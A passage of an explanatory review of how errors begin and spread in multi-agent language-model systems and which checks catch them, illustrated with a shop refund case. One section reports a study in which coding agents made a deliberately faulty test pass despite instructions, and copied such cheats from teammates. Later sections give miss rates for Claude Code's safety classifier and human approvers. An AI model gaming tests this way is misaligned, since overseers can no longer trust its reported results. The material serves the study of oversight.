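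The same researchers also found a large gain from a group of agents that people had designed. They wrote problems in which several investors trade shares, with the relevant prices buried in long tables. Each investor had one agent to extract the prices and another to do the calculations, while ordinary code ran the sequence and picked the winner. Anchan and Sen report from the study's results that this raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 with voting to 96.5 and cost 16% more. GPT-4o's score rose only from 22.1 to 22.6, presumably because it often failed even with a short input.

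This is the best evidence for chains in any of these studies, since the budgets were close and the gain was very large. It also fits the handoff model, because each agent avoided working with a long table and needed to pass on only a few numbers. But the code also contributed to the gain by handling the coordination and the final comparison, which the single model had to do itself. The researchers don't report how a single agent would have done with the same code.

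Nearly all these studies measure average accuracy, not whether a group succeeds more consistently than a single agent. Tunctürk and colleagues did test the same cases repeatedly, but with a vote among three models rather than a chain. Each model read the official hazard warnings for nine chemicals, ten times per chemical. The vote was wrong in one of the 90 runs, compared with 30 for the weakest model, seven for the middle one and none for GPT-5-mini. With only nine chemicals, the researchers could not establish whether the vote or GPT-5-mini was more reliable.

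## Where do errors begin in a chain, and how do they spread?

An error can enter a chain through the chain's design, one agent's mistake, a handoff between agents, or a final check that misses a problem. Successful groups of agents also make plenty of errors. The result depends heavily on whether a later agent corrects them, often more than on where they began.

### Four places where an error can begin

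Dana's refund could go wrong in any of these places:

| Origin | In Dana's case |
|---|---|
| Specification or division of the task | The shop gives no agent the job of checking that her card is still open |
| One agent's own mistake | The policy agent counts the thirty days from the order date, although they run from delivery |
| Handoff | The intake agent's form leaves out her sentence about the closed card |
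| Final check | The message agent tells her she has her money, although the payment system shows "pending" |

Poor division of the task caused the duplicated searches in Anthropic's early research system. Handoffs can also fail because of formatting alone. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a system that recruits agents for each task and needs the list of recruits in a set format. When AgentVerse ran on a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B, format errors made up 53% of its failures on a general-knowledge test and 57% on a mathematics test. That model dates from 2024, and newer ones probably follow formats more reliably. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting chain whose later stages gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

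The four origins overlap. The closed card is a handoff error because one agent had information that the next did not, but it is also a design error because the form had no field for that information. Calling it a design error is more useful to the shop, which can add the field. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that accidents can arise from interactions even when each component works as designed, so some failures involve no faulty agent.

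### The MAST taxonomy

The standard classification is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. They studied traces (recorded runs) in which multi-agent systems did not achieve their task's objectives, and identified 14 failure modes in three groups: system design issues, misalignment between agents, and task verification. These groups match three of the origins in the table. MAST has no separate group for an ordinary mistake by one agent, such as a miscounted date.

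Three people independently labelled 15 traces to test whether the categories were clear. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88. Kappa compares the observed rate of agreement $p_o$ with the rate $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

The collection has since grown to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, labelled by a language model. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which applies MAST to new systems, reports that in the original validation the model's labels had 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77 against experts. If both figures describe the same labels, chance alone would produce about 74% agreement, presumably because most failure modes are absent from most runs. Kappa is the better guide because it corrects for this chance agreement.

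A model that labels traces can also miss failures. *MASIF* (2026) reused 1,048 of the MAST traces in a larger collection and had a language model flag failures step by step. Two people then audited 45 traces and found 21 failures that the model had missed. Only five of those 21 appeared in both audits, so people miss many of them too.

MAST also comes from systems whose agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that some failures arise only when agents have separate principals and private information, as the shop's agent and the manufacturer's warranty agent do. Some MAST modes, such as an agent losing the shared conversation history, don't occur in that setting. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) argues that each system needs failure categories drawn from its own traces. A common list is still useful for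 comparing systems, though, and even that study treats MAST as a strong baseline.

### Successful runs contain errors too

Counting errors in failed runs can't show which errors caused the failures, because successful runs may contain the same ones. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared errors in successful and failed debates between agents. They built a list of error types from 3,211 failed debates among open-weight models. A language model then labelled errors in both kinds of debate without being told how each had ended.

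Of 500 successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successful and failed debates, and errors in using tools or evidence were also about equally common in both groups. The groups differed later in the debates, when failures to recover from an error appeared in 37% of successful debates and 94% of failed ones. A wrong framing of the question persisted in 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones.

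Part of that contrast follows from the definitions, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer has failed to recover from whatever caused it. The equal rates of reasoning errors are more informative. Giving agents a retrieval tool to find evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that combine several facts, while going from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

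### A planner, an executor and a critic

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tracked answers to multiple-choice questions through a chain of three agents. A "planner" answers first, an "executor" sees that answer and gives its own, and a "critic" sees both and gives the final one. Despite its name, the planner produces an answer, not a plan for the others to carry out. Because the questions were multiple choice, Barrak could mark the answer at every stage right or wrong.

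The 673 questions came from three benchmarks: 263 exam questions from AGIEval, 283 logic problems from LogiQA and 127 programming problems from PythonIO. Barrak tested eight arrangements of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude model, which is listed as Sonnet 4 in the results tables but as 3.5 Sonnet in the text. All are now several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

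In the simple version of the chain, each agent received the question and the current answer. In the structured version, the agents had defined roles and passed on validated outputs in a consistent format. Each chain in the table below starts with the planner, and each cell gives accuracy for the simple version, then the structured version.

| System | AGIEval | LogiQA | PythonIO |
|---|---|---|---|
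| GPT-4o alone | 43.7% | 67.5% | 69.3% |
| Claude alone | 58.2% | 79.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemini alone | 92.4% | 84.5% | 99.2% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o, GPT-4o | 57.4 → 77.2% | 71.5 → 71.4% | 73.2 → 89.0% |
| GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | 81.4 → 90.9% | 79.6 → 80.6% | 99.2 → 99.2% |
| Claude, GPT-4o, Claude | 89.0 → 86.7% | 78.5 → 79.9% | 63.8 → 96.9% |
| Claude, Claude, Claude | 89.0 → 89.7% | 79.6 → 79.5% | 61.4 → 97.6% |
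| Claude, Gemini, Gemini | 91.3 → 90.5% | 82.8 → 83.4% | 99.2 → 98.4% |
| Gemini, Claude, GPT-4o | 87.1 → 92.4% | 81.3 → 83.8% | 71.7 → 99.2% |
| Gemini, Gemini, GPT-4o | 91.3 → 92.4% | 78.5 → 82.3% | 71.7 → 98.4% |
| Gemini, Gemini, Gemini | 91.6 → 93.5% | 81.3 → 85.2% | 99.2 → 99.2% |

The structured version did better in 17 of the 24 comparisons, worse in five and the same in two. (For the chain of two Geminis and GPT-4o on LogiQA, the paper's text gives a larger gain than its table.) The largest gain was 36 percentage points, for three Claudes on PythonIO. But the best chain beat Gemini alone by only three questions on AGIEval and two on LogiQA, and tied with it on PythonIO. Barrak estimates that the structured chains cost two to three times as much as a single model.

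Barrak also concludes that unstructured chains reduce accuracy, but the table contradicts this for the weaker models. On every benchmark, three GPT-4os in a simple chain beat one GPT-4o, and three Claudes beat one Claude.

#### What raised the accuracy?

Barrak attributes the gains to an "accountable" protocol, which combines the structured handoffs with flags that record which agent introduced or repaired an error. The flags can't have raised accuracy, because the software computes them by comparing each answer with the answer key, and the agents never see them. So the gains must come from the changed roles or handoffs.

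Much of it appeared before any handoff took place. The planner sees only the question, just as a single model does, yet GPT-4o and Claude made far fewer errors as planners on AGIEval and PythonIO. Gemini's error rates hardly changed:

| Error rate, alone → as planner | AGIEval | LogiQA | PythonIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3 → 40.5% | 32.5 → 28.6% | 30.7 → 11.0% |
| Claude | 41.8 → 13.4% | 20.5 → 22.0% | 46.5 → 3.9% |
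| Gemini | 7.6 → 7.4% | 15.5 → 15.2% | 0.8 → 0.8% |

In the chain of three Claudes, the first Claude's answer on PythonIO was right 96% of the time, and the two later Claudes raised that by less than two points, to the 97.6% in the headline result. GPT-4o as planner was right on 89.0% of PythonIO questions, the same score as the whole chain of three GPT-4os. A likely explanation is that the planner's prompt gave the models more room to reason than they had when working alone. GPT-4o alone took a median of 0.7 seconds per question, which is enough time for little more than a one-letter answer. Barrak didn't test a model working alone with the planner's prompt, which would have shown whether this explanation is right.

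Structured handoffs seem to have helped when a weaker model came last. On PythonIO, simple chains that ended with GPT-4o scored 72% to 73%, close to GPT-4o alone, even when Gemini had gone first. The last agent apparently solved the problem from scratch and discarded a better answer. The structured chain of Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o had a final score of 99.2%, well above GPT-4o's score as planner, so GPT-4o must have kept many of Gemini's answers to problems it would have got wrong itself.

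#### Does the planner matter most?

Barrak finds that most failures originate with the planner. The rule for assigning blame works backwards from a wrong final answer. If the executor was right and the critic wrong, the critic is the origin. Otherwise, if the planner was right and the executor wrong, the executor is the origin. In every other case the planner is the origin, including when all three agents were wrong.

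The published rates imply that the eight structured chains gave 228 wrong final answers on AGIEval, and that all three agents were wrong in at least 198 of these cases. Some of those questions may have been too hard for any of the models. A better planner would not have helped with those, but the rule still counts them as planner failures. The conclusion that planners matter most is therefore partly a result of this rule.

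A fairer test is to change one agent and keep the others. Only one pair of chains differs in the planner alone. In that pair, replacing Claude with Gemini in front of two Geminis raised accuracy by 3.0 points on AGIEval, 1.8 on LogiQA and 0.8 on PythonIO. Replacing GPT-4o with Gemini as the critic behind two Geminis raised it by 1.1, 2.9 and 0.8 points, based on the table's figures. These few comparisons do not clearly show that the first position matters more than the last.

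#### Repair and harm

Barrak reports how often each model repaired a wrong answer from the previous agent or harmed a correct one. The rates are percentages of all the questions the model saw, although an agent can repair only wrong answers. Barrak describes them as covering all experiments, but they correspond to whole numbers of questions only for AGIEval. The published repair rate for Claude as an executor, for example, is 10.01%, or 79 of 789 questions.

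The formula for repair and harm given earlier needs repairs as a share of wrong answers and harms as a share of correct ones. For the critics, the published figures are enough to work these out:

| Critic | Published repair rate | Share of wrong answers repaired | Published harm rate | Share of correct answers harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.2% | 31% (41 of 134) | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude | 3.0% | 24% (16 of 68) | 1.9% | 2.2% |
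| Gemini | 2.7% | 25% (21 of 85) | 0.3% | 0.3% |

If each planner's error rate was the same in all its chains, Claude as executor repaired roughly half of the wrong answers it received, Gemini about 14% and GPT-4o about 8%. GPT-4o's published repair rate is almost twice Gemini's, but much of that gap exists because GPT-4o received more wrong answers.

In total, the planners on AGIEval were wrong in 377 of 2,104 runs, the executors in 287 and the critics in 228. Later agents thus removed about 40% of the errors, but they had only a few possible answers to choose from, whereas an agent handling a refund has no such list.

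### Predicting how far an error travels

Barrak's method shows whether the answer is right at each stage, but an error can change a message without yet changing the answer. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure such changes by running a group of agents twice, once normally and once with an injected error, such as a wrong date. A language model then scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. The scores cover four kinds of error, including false facts and irrelevant content.

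Their method, called REPA, fits two maps for each agent $v$ from these pairs. The map $A_v$ predicts how much the agent's input changes when the messages it receives change, and $M_v$ predicts how much its output changes as a result. For an error of size $z$ that enters at the start of a fixed sequence, the predicted change in the final output is

$$\hat{y} = M_n A_n \cdots M_2 A_2\, M_1 A_1\, z.$$

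Suppose that, for one kind of error, the intake agent passes on 90% of any change it receives, the policy agent 80% and the payment agent 50%. The final output then changes by $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 36\%$ of the original change. If an error can reach the end by several routes, REPA adds up their effects.

Yu and colleagues tested this on six set-ups of agents and three Qwen models. They compared each set-up's predicted and measured susceptibility, which is how much the final output changed relative to the injected error. The rank correlation averaged 0.84 for REPA and 0.47 for a regression that predicted the final output directly from the injected error. Knowing what each agent does with an error therefore helps to predict which set-ups are most vulnerable. REPA was only slightly better at predicting the size of the change, with a mean prediction error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from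 0 to 1, against 0.25 or 0.26 for the regression. The model that scored these runs was given information about which error had been injected and instructed not to use it, so the scoring wasn't fully blind.

The injected errors did far more damage when they reached several agents at once. An error in material that all the relevant agents read cut accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 points, depending on the model, while the same kind of error in one agent's input cut it by only about 2 to 4. When every agent has the same false information, none has a reason to correct the others. For the shop, an outdated policy page that three agents consult could therefore be much worse than one agent misreading the page.

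REPA can also help identify where to add information. Compared with no retrieval, giving retrieved evidence to the one agent it selected raised accuracy by an average of 19 points and used 16% more tokens. Much of that gain comes from having evidence, regardless of which agent receives it. Giving the evidence to every agent was more accurate for two of the three models, but giving it only to the selected agent used 55% to 60% as many tokens.

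### Errors that follow a correct message

REPA predicts no change in the output when the input doesn't change, so it can't describe an agent that receives a correct message and gets the next step wrong. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, allow for this. Their method, IE-Prop, reads a completed run and estimates the probability that each agent was wrong. It learns two effects for each message: $\delta^{(0)}$ if the sender was right and $\delta^{(1)}$ if the sender was wrong. With one sender $p$, the receiver's estimated risk is

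$$\hat{r}_v = \sigma\Big(b_v + (1-\hat{r}_p)\,\delta^{(0)} + \hat{r}_p\,\delta^{(1)}\Big),$$

where $\hat{r}_p$ is the sender's own estimated risk, $b_v$ reflects signs of uncertainty in the receiver's output, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. Take $b_v = -1$, $\delta^{(0)} = -1$ and $\delta^{(1)} = 2$. If the intake agent has a 10% risk of being wrong, the policy agent's risk is 15%. If the intake agent's risk is 60%, the policy agent's is 45%. A negative $\delta^{(1)}$ would describe an agent that spots the mistake and corrects it.

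The calculation starts at the first agent and moves down the chain, so the risk estimated for an early agent can affect the estimate for the last one. Ganguly and colleagues compared this method with one that replaced each sender's accumulated risk with an estimate based on that sender's output alone. They used AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher risk estimate than a right one, which is 0.5 for guessing. In four-agent sequences, tracking risk across steps raised AUROC from 0.631 to 0.655. The gain appeared in all nine combinations of benchmark and model size, but it is small, and a shop could not safely use such estimates to approve refunds.

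The method was better at spotting errors that began mid-chain. On medical questions where the previous agent had been right, its AUROC for spotting errors in the next agent's answer ranged from 0.68 with the smallest model to 0.88 with the largest. The largest model had only four billion parameters, which is small by current standards. IE-Prop also needs the receiving agent's finished output, so it can't stop a bad message before that agent reads it. Its estimates are predictions and do not establish what caused an error.

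### When agents copy conduct

A bad way of handling orders can affect every customer if other agents adopt it, whereas a false fact about Dana's order mainly affects Dana. Vaid (2026) studied this kind of spread in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, about 80% of which ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

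Each agent received a programming problem with several visible tests, one of which had a wrong expected answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told agents not to write code to fit particular tests, and to write "ABORT" and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of each other's submissions, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of the difference to a sentence in the team instructions that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who weren't given it.

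Once the record showed a teammate's cheat as "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid tested the label's effect by showing agents identical code and changing only its status. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Most agents still copied the code, presumably because it also showed them how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. A cheating method can therefore spread even when a reviewer rejects the work, if other agents can read what it rejected.

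Something similar could happen in the shop if its software marked a case "resolved" whenever the reply to the customer contained the word "refunded". One agent might write the word without making a payment, and other agents could then learn this quick way to close cases from the shared record. Comparing each handoff with the order database wouldn't reveal the problem, because no agent would have passed on a false statement about a particular order.

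Warnings from honest agents worked best before the software had accepted a cheat. After a message in the team chat named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents still cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was marked "accepted". A similar note in the record beside the code made almost no difference.

Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the work of six neighbours and no work was labelled "accepted". When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the honest agents did post warnings, the share of cheaters was 12% after three rounds.

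The evidence that cheating carries over to new work is weaker. When agents moved to a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated. A fresh context seems to remove most of the effect, whereas the false refund note survived in the shop's memory store.

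How readily cheating spreads also depends on the model. With one accepted cheat in the record, 96% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, compared with 58% of gpt-5.6-terra agents. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid tested only programming tasks and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results show how readily some agents copy a cheat, but not how often one would appear in a working system.

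## Which checks stop errors between agents?

A check between two agents works best when it can compare the first agent's output with a reliable record and correct mistakes before the next agent uses it. Review by other agents and voting among them are weaker checks because models tend to make the same errors. Human approval can also miss mistakes because people often approve agents' actions without looking closely.

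In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) measured how false figures travel through a chain of agents that writes financial reports. A researcher agent extracts figures from a company's official filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checks that the report is consistent. Only the researcher sees the filings. Singh and Pawar used software to change 346 of the researcher's figures, across 140 questions, before the analyst received them.

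In the paper's example, Boeing's cost of goods sold changes from 63.1 billion to 71.2 billion dollars:

| Agent | What happens to the figure |
|---|---|
| Researcher | States the cost as 71.2 billion dollars |
| Analyst | Calculates a rise of 8.3% in a year |
| Writer | Reports "significant cost headwinds" and links the rise to supply-chain disruptions |
| Reviewer | Approves the report as "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning" |

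The reviewer had no way to find the mistake, because the numbers in the report agreed with one another.

Singh and Pawar tested each agent's output in two ways. GPT-4o acted as a judge and looked for suspicious claims, but had no reference data. A matcher, which is ordinary software, compared the numbers with trusted values.

| Output checked | Found by the model judge | Found by the matcher | Found by either |
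|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

A separate experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash in all four roles and compared three arrangements: no check, a matcher after the reviewer, and a matcher at every handoff. The handoff matchers were gates, meaning checks that can correct or stop what one agent passes to the next. They marked wrong figures and added an instruction for the next agent to use corrected ones.

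| | No check | End check | Gate at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| False figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of false figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

### Do early checks beat late ones?

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the end check could detect errors but not correct them. The small drop from 60.7% to 58.4% is therefore presumably chance. A fair comparison would have let the end check send the report back.

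There would have been many false figures to send back, because the matcher in the detection test still found 67.1% of them after the reviewer had finished. The writer's text in the Boeing example still contains the $71.2 billion figure, which anyone with the filing could look up, although Singh and Pawar argue that later agents destroy the information needed to check a claim.

Their mathematical model has a similar problem. It gives each handoff an escape probability, the chance that a false figure gets past the gate there. These are 24.6% after the researcher, 48.3% after the analyst and 89.3% after the writer. Multiplying them, as in the series rule, predicts that

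$$0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 \approx 10.6\%$$

of false figures will survive, but the measured rate was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to changes of format, such as "71.2 billion" becoming "71.2B". A more basic reason is that the multiplication needs each later gate's rate among the figures that earlier gates missed, whereas the published rates are shares of all 346. The gate after the researcher caught 261 figures, and all three gates together caught 266. The two later gates therefore caught only five of the 85 figures that had escaped the earliest one. Eighty figures, or 23.1%, escaped every gate. Fewer survived to the final report because some dropped out along the way, as many did even without checks.

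The 89.3% miss rate also overstates how hard finished prose was to check. In the gated chain, only 24.6% of the original 346 false figures were still in the writer's text. The gate after the writer flagged 10.7% of the 346, which is about 43% of those it could have found. By the same calculation, the gate after the researcher flagged 78% and the one after the analyst flagged 74%. Some of the decline in the detection table may have the same cause, since a matcher can't find a figure that the writer has left out.

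It still helps to check early. Correcting Boeing's costs right after the researcher finishes means changing one number, but after the writer finishes, someone must also recalculate the 8.3% and withdraw the explanation about supply chains. In a chain that takes real-world actions, an early check may be the only useful one. The shop has to check Dana's refund before the payment agent calls `issue_refund`, because checking the closing email would be too late to stop the payment.

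The high catch rate also depended on trusted figures. In the detection test, the matcher's reference data even included the researcher's output from before the software changed it, which a working system would not have. The shop has an order database, so a gate could compare the price and delivery date in a handoff with the original record. But the shop has no equivalent record of whether the kettle leaks, and comparing the fields would not reveal that the intake agent had left out Dana's sentence about her closed card.

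Reports scored lower for quality with the gates (3.93) than with the end check (4.44). Singh and Pawar attribute this mainly to 87 of the 266 figures that the gates caught, where the next agent dropped the false value but didn't use the correct one, leaving a gap in the report. Only one of the 266 interventions rejected a correct value. Chance may explain some of the difference, since reports with the end check scored 0.28 higher than unchecked reports even though that check changed nothing. The score also measured only internal consistency, so a fluent report with a false figure could score higher than an accurate one with a gap.

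### Three agents and one wrong page

When there is no trusted record, a developer can have several agents do the same job and take the majority answer. Suppose the shop uses three policy agents, each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least two of them are:

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 97.2\%.$$

Now suppose all three agents read the same policy page, which is correct 90% of the time, and a wrong page makes all of them wrong. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Together, the three agents are right $0.9 \times 0.972 = 87.5\%$ of the time, compared with 81% for a single agent reading that page. Adding more agents could not raise accuracy above the page's 90%.

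A shared fault also changes which votes are worth checking. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026) calculate the effect for nine agents that are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 1.96% of cases. If a shared fault raises each agent's error rate to 80% in one case out of ten, the majority is wrong in 11.57%. With these numbers, the natural policy of checking close votes is also the best one.

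But if the shared fault raises the error rate to 90%, a unanimous vote is wrong 24% of the time. If a shop can check about a quarter of cases, checking close votes leaves 9.98% of verdicts wrong, which is worse than the 9.41% left by checking at random. Checking the cases with the largest expected benefit, starting with the unanimous ones, leaves 6.73% wrong. These calculations use artificial votes, and a shop would need to know its own error rates to apply them.

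Language models do share many errors in practice. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. A standard formula converts $k$ correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi},$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two models' errors. Here it was 0.391, so nine votes carried as much information as 2.18 independent ones. However many similar models joined the panel, the number could not rise above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. The panel was 72.0% accurate, and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, though independent voters of the same quality would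 almost never have been wrong. Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people often disagreed.

An exam with more clear-cut answers gave a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

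A vote among models cannot produce the right answer when every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested failed on the same 5.2% of problems in one mathematics set, so no vote among them could score above 94.8% on that set. Choosing models from different developers should help somewhat, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make more similar errors. It also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, so using better models may not make voting safer.

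The three-model vote that Tunctürk and colleagues tested was part of a working chain of agents. One agent found a chemical's official page, another captured it as images, and a safety agent read the hazard codes from those images. Only the safety agent ran on three models, and the software kept each code that a majority of them reported.

The study recorded one failure in 90 votes and none by the best model, GPT-5-mini. It estimates a failure rate of 1.2% to 5.0% for the vote and 0.05% to 3.6% for GPT-5-mini. These ranges overlap, and they are probably still too narrow because they treat repeated runs on nine chemicals as independent. If each chemical is counted once, and as a failure if any run failed, the ranges widen to 12–40% for the vote and 0.4–34% for GPT-5-mini, so the study can't show which is more reliable.

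The vote failed once, when a server error removed one of the three models and one of the remaining two omitted a code, leaving that code with only one of the two votes it needed. Software that combines answers therefore needs testing too, including for how it handles a missing agent. All three models also read the same saved page, so the vote couldn't have corrected a mistake by the agents that found and captured that page.

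### A vote on every step

Voting works much better when errors are nearly independent. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 ($2^{20}-1$) moves. Their system, MAKER, made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model.

Each agent in MAKER makes one move. It receives the rules, a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and it returns the next move and the new position. Several agents answer the same question independently, and an answer wins once it has $k$ more votes than any other. If each agent is right with probability $p$, and the wrong ones all give the same wrong answer, the vote is right with probability

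$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

To solve the whole puzzle, the vote has to pick the right answer a million times in a row. If agents are right 99% of the time, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of finishing without an error, and a lead of four gives about 99%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger lead. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, which was enough because the model made about one error in a thousand short answers.

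MAKER also tried to keep errors independent by discarding any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format, then asking again. Long answers were wrong about 10% of the time. Discarding suspect answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, but one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

Few tasks divide so neatly. With a fixed strategy, each position in the puzzle has one correct next move, so software can count matching answers. The researchers also gave the agents the strategy to follow, and they acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle. The shop could hold a vote on whether to approve Dana's refund, but software couldn't count votes on the email to her in the same way, because two good emails would rarely match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems can't be divided this way. Their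 early experiments with agents that divide the task themselves gave promising results on multiplying large numbers, a task that also has exact answers.

### What each kind of check can catch

For most handoffs, the practical choice is among four kinds of check, which developers can also combine:

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses | Cost | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured fields | Missing or badly formed values, such as a refund with no amount | Wrong values in the right format, and facts that have no field | Almost nothing per run, once someone has designed the form | Unusual but valid cases that don't fit the form |
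| Tests and rules | Breaches of a written rule, such as a refund larger than the price paid | Any error that no rule covers | Little per run, but someone must maintain the rules and reference data | Few with exact rules, mostly from unexpected formats |
| Reviewing agent | Contradictions, weak reasoning and actions that nobody requested | Plausible errors, and errors that both models tend to make | At least one more model call | Many or few, depending on how cautious the developer makes it |
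| Human approval | Poor judgement, and conflicts with facts that only people know | Whatever the request doesn't show, and much more when requests are frequent | A person's time and attention, and a delay | Few when people approve nearly everything |

Fields and rules take few resources to run and are repeatable, but *VReAct* (2026) points out that a rule passes any output with errors it doesn't cover. A limit based on the purchase price would stop the shop from refunding £390 for Dana's £39 kettle, but not from refunding £39 for a kettle she had broken herself.

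Structured handoffs improved most of the chains that Barrak tested, but Singh and Pawar did not compare structured handoffs with their gates. In the Boeing example, a field recording where the figure appeared in the filing would have let a later agent with access to the filing check the original number.

A reviewing agent can check things that no written rule covers, but it has trouble with plausible errors. When Singh and Pawar asked four other models to look for false figures straight after the researcher, the best, Qwen3.5, found 87% and the weakest, Llama 3, found 51%. All four were better at spotting altered percentages than altered dollar amounts, since a large company's costs could easily be several billion higher or lower. Singh and Pawar report no false-alarm rate for these models, which is a serious omission because a model that flagged every figure would have found 100% of the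 false ones.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports how often a reviewing model in a real product blocks ordinary actions and misses dangerous ones. The reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier, judges a coding agent's riskier actions before they run. A quick first pass wrongly blocks 8.5% of ordinary actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. The model then reasons about the blocked actions and allows some of them, which lowers the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4% but raises the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%. The rates for missed actions come from only 52 real cases.

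If one action in a thousand is dangerous, 10,000 actions include ten dangerous ones. The full check would stop about eight of them and block 40 safe actions. The quick pass alone would stop about nine and block 850 safe actions. Catching one more dangerous action would therefore mean about 800 more false alarms.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to justify a bad action. It also checks the task an orchestrator hands to a subagent and the work the subagent returns. The first check is necessary because the subagent receives the orchestrator's instruction where a user's request would normally be, so a task that no user authorised would look authorised. This check can block the handoff, whereas the second only adds a warning. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified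 the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented.

### How closely people review agents' actions

A person can have information that no agent in the chain has, such as the fact that Dana phoned about her card that morning. That information helps only if the person looks at the request before approving it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most requests are safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

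Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing human approval with its own classifier, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. The decline within sessions is still good evidence that frequent requests wear down attention. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, which suggests that they think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones, although plans also give people more to disagree with.

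Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code doesn't replace reviewing the actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

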